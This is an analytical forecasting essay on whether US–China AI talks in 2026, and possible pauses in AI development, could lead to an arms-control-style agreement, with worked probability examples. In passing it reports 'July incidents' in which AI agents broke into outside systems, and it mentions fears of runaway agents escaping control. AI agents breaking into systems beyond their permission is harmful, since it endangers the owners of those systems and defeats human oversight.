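On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

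Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump told reporters that having at least minimal safeguards was a good thing. Asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *US President Donald Trump Spoke With His Chinese Counterpart Xi Jinping About AI*).

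Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but it does not limit what either country may develop.

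United Daily News' *US–China AI Dialogue Takes the Stage*, a report from Taiwan, said the two sides had set the officials' own session for 27 November, but it is unclear whether the officials met that day. One forecaster scoring a prediction that the governments would "hold an AI exchange by the end of November" might count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, while another might require a meeting of the two delegations. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

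### Would American restraint bring China to the table?

Before the May summit, McGuire saw three ways to change Beijing's incentives. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope China kept to an agreement. The United States could instead widen its lead by closing the loopholes in those controls. Or it could wait for an AI disaster to change Beijing's priorities. He recommended the second, combined with a dialogue limited to safety.

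McGuire expects that if China were far behind and frightened by American capabilities, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He thinks it would then comply for fear that superior American AI would detect cheating. He also writes that any agreement reached under present conditions would be impossible to verify, and he does not explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre. A larger American lead would also give the United States less reason to accept limits, even if it made China more willing to do so.

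Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the American lead in AI makes it easier for Washington to talk, because Trump's confidence in being ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If Chan is right, a pause that let China close the gap could make Washington less willing to talk, whatever its effect on Beijing. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

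Bessent also wants American companies to keep their lead, but mainly to protect against dangerous Chinese models, not to make China negotiate. His position on slowing down is less fixed than his remark of 8 September suggests. Later that month he said the AI companies were responsible for what their agents did and could slow their research whenever they liked (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says US and China Will Hold AI Safety Talks Again in Shenzhen in Two Months*). The two remarks are compatible if he opposes a government pause but would let companies stop on their own.

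The R Street Institute objects to limits of either kind. It warns that if the United States voluntarily restricted its AI companies, other countries would use the time to catch up or overtake them. One of its examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage. Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. R Street adds that AI has nothing like tonnage for an inspector to measure.

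This example is more relevant to whether an agreement is worth signing than to whether a pause would help produce one, because Japan exploited a treaty that the powers had already negotiated. R Street does support dialogue, crisis channels and shared understandings about military AI, which is close to what Trump and Xi agreed to in September and November. By its standards, the governments have achieved most of what they should attempt.

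The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to go further and discuss slowing development. It argues that they need a common interest, not mutual trust. An AI system that escaped control could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and the party may fear reckless American companies more than its own. The Center therefore proposes that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the July incidents and answering questions. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that the United States can influence China if it will "honestly show what we're observing and what we're doing about it".

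After that briefing, the Americans would ask directly whether China would consider ways to pace development. The Center also wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI under human control. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of this research even if China did not do the same, because Chinese developers could use it to make their own models safer. Publishing safety research would hurt an American company far less than halting training, so most of R Street's objection does not apply to this part of the proposal.

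Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, considered 2026 a much better time for talks than 2024 because both sides had begun to take extreme risks seriously. He cited safety tests by Shanghai AI Lab whose results, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, resembled Anthropic's. Singer wanted the governments to compare testing methods. He did not ask the United States to hold back first, and he rejected any deal that would trade chips for safety promises.

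McGuire and Singer therefore agree on more than their arguments about pressure and cooperation might suggest. Both want narrow talks about safety, and neither would relax the chip controls to get them. They disagree about whether such talks can achieve much before the American lead grows. US Representative Yassamin Ansari does want to pause advanced AI development "with urgency", but as domestic regulation rather than as a first step in negotiating with Beijing.

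Anyone who proposes a bilateral pause also has to say what would end it. The Center for American Progress suggests that the governments define the kind of threat that would require them to slow down, but does not propose a condition for speeding up again. The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues sets one, a years-long record of making AI systems safe, but two governments could easily disagree about whether researchers had met it. The country that expected to be ahead after a restart would have an incentive to declare too early that the danger was over. A government that could not see how a pause would end might well refuse to begin one, even if it believed the danger was real.

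McGuire, Singer, R Street and the Center for American Progress do not name ripeness theory, but some of their reasoning resembles it. McGuire wants to persuade Beijing that it cannot win by racing, which is half of a stalemate. The Center relies on fear of a shared catastrophe. Singer judges timing when he compares 2026 with 2024, but he bases his judgement on what each side had learned about AI, not on pain or deadlock.

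### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials have said repeatedly that they want to talk. On 28 September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was ready to continue exchanges with the United States through the AI dialogue, and that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's *China to Keep Communicating With the US Through Intergovernmental AI Dialogue* (2026)). In New York in November, Ambassador Xie Feng asked both countries to keep the focus on cooperation and manage their differences (iFeng's *Bessent: US to Focus on "Superintelligence" With China at APEC in Shenzhen* (2026)). On 13 November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue on AI and criticised treating too many subjects as security matters (VOV's *China Again Calls on the US to Strengthen AI Cooperation* (2026)). He probably had American export controls in mind.

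Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's words as quoted by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had said much the same earlier in the year, when China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that people in China use several definitions of "loss of control", while American readers may take Xi's words as concern about runaway AI. The two presidents may therefore have agreed on a phrase but meant different things by it.

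Other Chinese statements set conditions. Around the time of the G20 ministers' meetings in North Carolina, China Central Television (CCTV) named two principles for talks in a post. The governments should separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States should first prove that any rules also bind its own companies. CCTV also asked why the US government had not investigated companies such as Anthropic and subjected them to outside audits.

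The second principle is the best available evidence that American restraint might matter to Beijing, since under it the United States would act before China. But the steps it calls for are audits and disclosure, and a company could comply with both while training at full speed.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition already, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and the federal government restricted the release of several American models while leaving Chinese open models alone. That judgement is generous, since a Chinese official who wanted proof would have little to inspect. The federal rules are secret, and the audits the Center mentions, under an Illinois law, do not begin until January 2028.

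Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, was more hopeful in early October. *What Will the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss in November?* said that the policy window had opened and that both sides were willing. It predicted that the November session would work on a common classification of risks and on rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for failing to report. The account made this judgement of timing in advance and specified a month and some topics, but it did not say what result would have shown that the window was closed. Trump's remark that he and Xi had not discussed definitions suggests that the leaders, at least, had not begun work on a common classification of risks.

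The debate in the Chinese press goes beyond incident reporting. Three days before the planned session, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in Caixin's *What Should the US–China AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* that the governments turn to what developers must do before they release a system.

The chip controls of 16 November closed some of the loopholes McGuire had complained about, and China's response gave an early indication of how Beijing reacts to more pressure. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States. "We're having some patience," said Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, who added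 that China still had many options (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

So far, Beijing has neither retaliated strongly nor offered limits on its AI. A week is too short to judge McGuire's policy, which assumes a gap that would take years to widen. Xi also has a reason for patience unrelated to AI, because he wants stable relations with Washington before a party leadership congress in 2027.

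### Two readings of the same record

The signs of ripeness that Zartman and de Soto list for mediators can support opposite accounts of these months. A supporter of the theory would say that the conflict was at last becoming ripe, and a sceptic would say that nothing in the record required ripeness:

| Event in 2026 | Supporter's reading | Sceptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into outside systems | A narrow escape showed both governments that worse could follow | Officials were alarmed, but the harm was bearable |
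| The United States tightened chip controls and China held back | Neither government can win by escalating | Washington is still escalating, so it still expects to win |
| Both leaders endorsed human control of AI | They acknowledged a shared danger | They endorsed a principle that cost them nothing |
| They set up an incident channel and a dialogue | Each saw that the other was looking for a way out | Each wanted calmer trade relations while the race continued |
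| They announced no limits on AI development | Nobody has yet constructed an attractive deal | Neither government wants one |

The supporter's account is weakest on the stalemate. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence" and called the technology "almost completely good". Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips. Chinese officials spoke of risks and cooperation but did not say their country was stuck. As Fearon explains, leaders often hide feeling stuck, so their silence does not prove they did not feel that way. But a supporter who relies on hidden feelings has no independent evidence for them.

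The sceptical view that the governments were only managing their trade relations does not easily explain why Bessent named runaway AI agents among the risks on which he wanted a common understanding. Nor does it easily explain why both presidents kept raising AI even though chip controls had made it an awkward subject. The July incidents may have changed what officials feared even if they did not create a deadlock.

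If the talks were serious and neither government felt trapped, they are a counterexample to Zartman's theory, much like the test ban talks of the 1990s.

Walter's test of good faith, which is whether the parties take steps that require a sacrifice, can help show whether negotiations are serious before their outcome is known. By early December neither government had publicly accepted supervision or announced an important concession. Serious negotiations on limiting AI had probably not begun, and the conflict was probably not ripe. This fits Zartman's theory, but it also fits almost any other theory of why rivals avoid arms control, so it is only weak evidence for Zartman's.

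A forecaster should therefore give most of the 2026 announcements a likelihood ratio close to 1. It would be more informative if a Chinese or American leader told his own public that more chips could not secure a lasting lead, or if either government accepted foreign inspectors in a data centre. Before Trump and Xi meet in Miami, supporters and sceptics could record how they would interpret each of these events.

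### Did the company pauses lead to the talks?

The pauses and the dialogue may have come within a few months of each other because both were responses to the July incidents. Those incidents gave companies a reason to stop training and repair their safeguards, and officials a reason to want an emergency channel. This is a simpler explanation than that the pauses helped to produce the dialogue.

The order of events does not support a causal link. AI was on the leaders' agenda in May, two months before the companies disclosed the incidents. The first session took place during a scheduled round of trade talks, and much of the urgency also came from trade. A tariff truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders' first two summits of the year produced an agreement to extend it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech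 disputes linger*. The same officials would probably have met in the same months without any company pause.

The companies that paused restarted after improving their own safeguards, not after China offered anything. When Bessent described his September talks with He Lifeng, he gave as reasons runaway agents, attackers outside government control and the need for an emergency line. He did not cite American restraint. It could still have had some effect in private, for example by making a Chinese official more willing to believe that American companies took the danger seriously.

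Supporters of pressure could make the same mistake in reverse. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, Xi embraced Trump at the airport two days later, and within a week Beijing had extended its concession on minerals. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing courted Trump partly to stop further controls. But the summit was already scheduled, and China was trying to protect its access to chips and its trade truce, without offering to restrict its AI companies.

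The Chinese delegation's records might partly settle whether the pauses affected the talks, if they showed that officials had discussed the pauses and changed an offer because of them. In the meantime, a pause that began on a date announced well in advance would be better evidence than the 2026 pauses, particularly if no incident or summit happened around the same time.

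## A worked forecast of an AI agreement

Published forecasts of an AI agreement between the United States and China range from 1 to 70 percent. The range is wide mainly because the questions differ. Some are about a treaty and others about any agreement, and their deadlines run from 2025 to 2040.

### What forecasters have published

The Metaculus question closest to a negotiated AI pause asks whether the US and China will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A second Metaculus question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), is broader because a treaty that only monitored AI development would also count. A third, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, asks only whether both countries will sign such a treaty. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* lists these two treaty questions together. A fourth question,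 *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, does not require China to take part.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has two relevant questions, though few people have traded on either. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* only counts a moratorium that bans training or deploying AI systems above some threshold and includes serious enforcement. *AI Singularity (props)* lists an agreement between at least the United States and China to restrict frontier AI research as a possible outcome.

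| Outcome | Platform | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029 | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% |
| Both are party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030 | Metaculus | November 2025 | 17% |
| Both sign such a treaty before 2030 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 26% |
| At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety organisation before 2029 | Metaculus | July 2026 | 35% |
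| International moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 | Manifold | March 2026 | 23% |
| US and China sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027 | Manifold | March 2026 | 6% |

The highest forecast is for the new organisation, which would not have to limit anyone's AI. Between December 2024 and October 2025, Metaculus users' forecast of a signed treaty fell from 35 to 26 percent for one before 2030, and from 70 to 50 percent for one before 2040. Only 26 people had answered the treaty question, compared with 144 for the question about limits before 2029. All these forecasts were made before the two governments opened their dialogue in September 2026.

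Experts have been less precise. Brandt and Segal surveyed experts for the Council on Foreign Relations between April and June 2026 and reported the 362 responses in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. More than 80 percent of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. When asked what could lead to a binding multilateral agreement, respondents most often answered a deal between Washington and Beijing. That does not mean they expected one, and CFR calls it "a dim prospect" in its commentary on the survey. Of the respondents who gave their location, 84 percent were in North America, so the survey shows little about views in China.

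Jeremie Harris is more definite, telling Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government. He expects Trump to negotiate directly with Xi after an AI incident has killed people. A deal between the two presidents might count as an agreement on Metaculus but not as a treaty, so the 9 percent question could resolve as yes even if Harris is right about the Senate.

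None of these forecasts is conditional on an AI pause. On Metaculus, 11 people forecast the chance of a US–China AI treaty depending on whether the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. They gave the treaty a 1 percent chance if that happened and 5 percent if it did not. Another Metaculus question had a condition closer to a pause, US restrictions on computing power before 2026, but it concerned the effect on AI rather than on diplomacy. The 12 people who answered estimated that AI systems would be able to develop AI software in July 2028 with the restrictions and in April 2027 without them.

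People have also bet on whether a pause will happen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the 40% figure on 10 October. The market gives forecasters an estimate of the chance of a pause, but not of how a pause would change the chance of an agreement.

Even a well-designed conditional question would not fully isolate the effect of a US pause on the chance of an agreement. Suppose forecasters gave an agreement a 20 percent chance if the United States paused and 8 percent if it did not. Part of that difference would arise because leaders frightened enough to pause might already want a deal. A question about a pause with an unrelated cause, such as a court order or a power shortage, would be more informative.

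### From the first talks to a treaty in force

Zartman's theory covers only the opening of serious negotiations, whereas most of these forecasts are about agreements that governments have already signed or joined.

Several steps separate a dialogue from a treaty. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a dialogue that "is not a negotiation at all", in which each side would describe how it identifies and handles a specific danger. Such a dialogue might produce shared understandings, like the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, without formal commitments. The dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 has so far been of this kind. Before becoming parties to a treaty, the two countries would still have to negotiate it seriously, sign it and ratify it.

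Forecasters on Metaculus seem to think a treaty could be signed but not ratified in time. In October 2025 they gave a 26 percent chance that both countries would sign a treaty before 2030, but only a 16 percent chance that both would be party to one by then. If the same people had given both answers, they would have implied about a 62 percent chance that a signed treaty would bind both countries in time. Neither country has ratified the 1996 test ban treaty.

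For the earlier steps, a forecaster can write:

P(signature) = P(serious negotiations) × P(signature | serious negotiations)

The published 9 percent forecast of an agreement before 2029 is compatible with quite different views about whether the two governments will ever negotiate seriously. If serious negotiations would have a 30 percent chance of producing an agreement in time, the chance that they begin must also be 30 percent. If they would have a 60 percent chance of success, the chance that they begin must be 15 percent. If ripeness is necessary for such negotiations, the chance of ripeness must be at least as high as the chance that they begin.

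The deadline matters too. Test ban talks opened in 1958 and took nearly five years to produce the 1963 treaty. Negotiators needed more than two and a half years to finish the comprehensive test ban. If talks on limiting AI opened in mid-2027, negotiators would have about eighteen months to meet the Metaculus deadline. So even if a forecaster correctly predicted that the conflict was about to ripen, an agreement might not come before 2029.

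A pause might also help negotiators finish an agreement, even if it didn't make them more likely to start talks. Scher and colleagues expect every party to want assurance that the others are not running secret AI projects. Harris says that the United States cannot yet confidently verify that China has stopped. If engineers used the pause to solve this problem, the two governments would be more likely to sign even if neither felt more stuck or more hopeful, and a forecaster who judged the pause only by its effect on ripeness would miss this benefit.

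### An agreement before the disaster

Zartman concedes that his theory makes preventive diplomacy look unpromising, because parties rarely feel a hurting stalemate long before a conflict becomes serious. The kind of AI treaty Scher and colleagues want would be preventive, since it would have to come before anyone built superhuman AI.

A forecaster who relied on Zartman would therefore start with a low probability, but his evidence on this point is thin. He acknowledges that few if any scholars have studied early settlements. He thinks parties may perceive a stalemate at a low level of conflict, where it is fairly easy to start solving the problem, or at a high level, as in the best-known cases. When governments settle a dispute early, there is no war for historians to write about, so a theory based mainly on wars will tend to underestimate how often early settlement happens. The Antarctic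 Treaty, for example, banned weapons in Antarctica before anyone had deployed them there.

The published forecasts also include agreements that would come too late to prevent the first disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts in May and June. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurred, the median estimate was a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, though a product of two medians is only a rough guide.

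More than 70 percent of the respondents to Brandt and Segal's survey thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9 percent thought it would have little effect. The CFR commentary on this result says respondents named an accident the "most likely trigger for change". That is a stronger claim, because an accident could have a large effect and still be unlikely.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an accident could contribute to a forecast. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a serious accident before 2029. After an accident the chance of an agreement by that date would be 45 percent, and without one it would be 5 percent. The overall chance is then:

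0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.09

This matches the Metaculus forecast, but half of the probability comes from agreements reached after an accident. If a pause prevented the accident and changed nothing else, the chance of an agreement would fall from 9 to 5 percent, yet few people would call that a bad result. The probability of an agreement is a poor measure of whether a pause is worthwhile if it would take a disaster to produce the agreement.

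An agreement could also come too late to do what its supporters want. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, which builds on a 2023 analysis by Oliver Guest, examines whether the United States or China will recognise the danger before an agreement can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction. None of the forecasting questions in the table makes this distinction, so a treaty signed in December 2028 would count the same even if companies had already built the systems it was meant to prevent.

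### Why a pause could help or hurt

A short calculation shows why Zartman's theory does not say whether a pause would make a ripe moment more likely. Let S be the chance that both governments perceive a hurting stalemate within some period, and W the chance that, if they do, they also see a way out. Then:

P(ripe) = S × W

If S is 0.4 and W is 0.3, the chance of ripeness is 0.12. These inputs are illustrative, as are all the others in this calculation. Suppose that a pause relieves some of the pressure and lowers S to 0.3. To keep the chance of ripeness at 0.12, W would have to rise to 0.4, because 0.12 ÷ 0.3 = 0.4. The pause helps only if it raises W above that level:

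| | S | W | Chance of ripeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| The pause creates a lot of hope | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| The pause creates a little hope | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.105 |

Zartman says that both elements are necessary, but not how much a pause would change either, so his theory allows both outcomes. It does limit the chance of ripeness to at most S, since W cannot be greater than 1. In this example, a pause that cut S below 0.12 would make a ripe moment less likely however much trust it created. Even then, an agreement could become more likely if officials used the time to prepare or to improve verification.

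#### A unilateral pause

McGuire's argument implies that a unilateral American pause would lower S, because China would expect to catch up and feel less stuck. But S depends on how stuck both governments feel, and in 2026 Washington, not Beijing, claimed to be winning. If a pause ended the American lead, it might convince American officials that they could not win the race.

Suppose the chance of China feeling stuck is 0.8 and, if it does, the chance of the United States feeling stuck too is 0.5. S is then 0.4. If a pause changed these figures to 0.5 and 0.6, S would fall to 0.3. If it changed them to 0.7 and 0.7, S would rise to 0.49.

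The second result is doubtful because the United States could end its own pause at any time, so its officials might respond to a lost lead by racing again. They might also have little time to decide. In June 2026, 49 forecasters on Metaculus expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be only about two months on each of three measures, far less than McGuire's estimate of eight months.

The effect on W is also uncertain. Restraint might persuade Beijing that Washington wanted a deal, but only if Beijing saw it as an offer and not as weakness, the danger Pruitt warns of. The American companies that paused in 2026 made no such offer. If the United States paused and China did not respond, officials in Washington would have more reason to believe Bessent's claim that "the Chinese won't pause", and American hopes of a deal could fall.

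#### A coordinated pause

The effect of a coordinated pause depends on who takes part. If only companies in democratic countries slowed down, as in the second step of Amodei's plan, S and W would change much as they would under a unilateral pause.

If American and Chinese developers slowed down together, neither side would gain on the other, and each could see whether the other kept its word. W would probably rise more than after a unilateral pause. S would probably fall, because the race would hurt both sides less. Greig and Diehl's mixed results on peacekeepers give some reason to worry about that fall in S.

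Some pressure would remain, because other countries would keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues think that under an American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement, the next closest developer would overtake the two countries in perhaps a couple of years. Both governments would have a reason to turn their pause into a wider treaty before then.

A joint pause would almost certainly require some negotiation between Washington and Beijing, so it is unlikely to be the reason they first talk. A forecaster should instead ask how a pause would change the chance of their signing a more lasting agreement. She should also avoid counting the pause both as a cause of negotiations and as evidence that negotiations have started.

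### How far a sign of ripeness should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an agreement a 10 percent chance and then sees a possible sign of ripeness, such as a leader admitting that the race is costing too much. Suppose also that such a sign appears in 70 percent of the cases that lead to an agreement and 40 percent of those that do not.

Of 1,000 hypothetical situations like this, 100 lead to an agreement, and 70 of those show the sign. The other 900 lead to no agreement, and 360 of those also show it. An agreement therefore follows in 70 of the 430 situations with the sign, or about 16 percent, and in 30 of the 570 without it, or about 5 percent.

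A weaker sign changes much less:

| How often the sign appears before an agreement | How often it appears otherwise | Likelihood ratio | Forecast if seen | Forecast if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 1.75 | 16% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% | 8% |

These percentages are also illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI agreements. The events of 2026 are probably closer to the weaker sign, because supporters and sceptics of ripeness theory could both explain most of them.

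A forecaster could apply this to the Metaculus forecast of 9 percent on 4 June 2026. By early December, about 25 of the original 31 months remained. If an agreement was equally likely at any time, six months without one would lower the forecast to about 7 percent. She would then treat the new dialogue, the incident channel and the leaders' remarks about human control as a single piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would bring her forecast back to about 9 percent, while a ratio of 1.75 would bring it to about 12 percent.

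She should count those events as one sign because they came out of the same few meetings. Treating related events as independent can quickly inflate a forecast. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.75, would raise a 10 percent forecast to 25 percent, but if one summit produced both, the second adds little. If she starts from a Metaculus forecast updated since the November summit, she should not adjust it again for the same public news, because the forecasters there have already had the chance to account for it.

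### Indicators to fix in advance

An indicator is useful only if people with opposite views would agree on whether it had occurred. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert had given a 50 percent chance by 2030. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. If the question had not specified "initial release", forecasters would have disagreed about whether the suspension settled it.

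A Manifold question about a joint American–Chinese statement on an AI safety benchmark is a good model. It requires a document that both governments have officially published and that is backed by a cabinet member or a deputy, so a vague sentence in one side's account of a summit would not be enough. It lists the government websites to check, and in a dispute, reports from at least two major news agencies also count.

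A forecaster could set similar rules for the indicators below, with the end of 2027 as the deadline for all but the last. She should write down beforehand how likely each indicator would be if an agreement were coming, and how likely if not.

- A head of government or senior minister in either country tells an audience at home that more chips or larger models cannot secure a lasting lead. This would be evidence of a perceived stalemate.
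- Senior officials in both countries say publicly that limits on AI development are negotiable and that they believe the other side wants them too. This would be evidence of a way out.
- Both governments name delegations with a published mandate to negotiate limits, and the delegations meet at least twice. If they only exchange views on risks, it does not count.
- Either government lets foreign inspectors check how a data centre uses its chips, even as a trial.
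- The United States halts large training runs for at least 60 days, and within 90 days of the announcement China makes a written proposal for limits that mentions the halt. If the halt takes place and no such proposal follows, that counts against the claim that American restraint brings China to negotiate.
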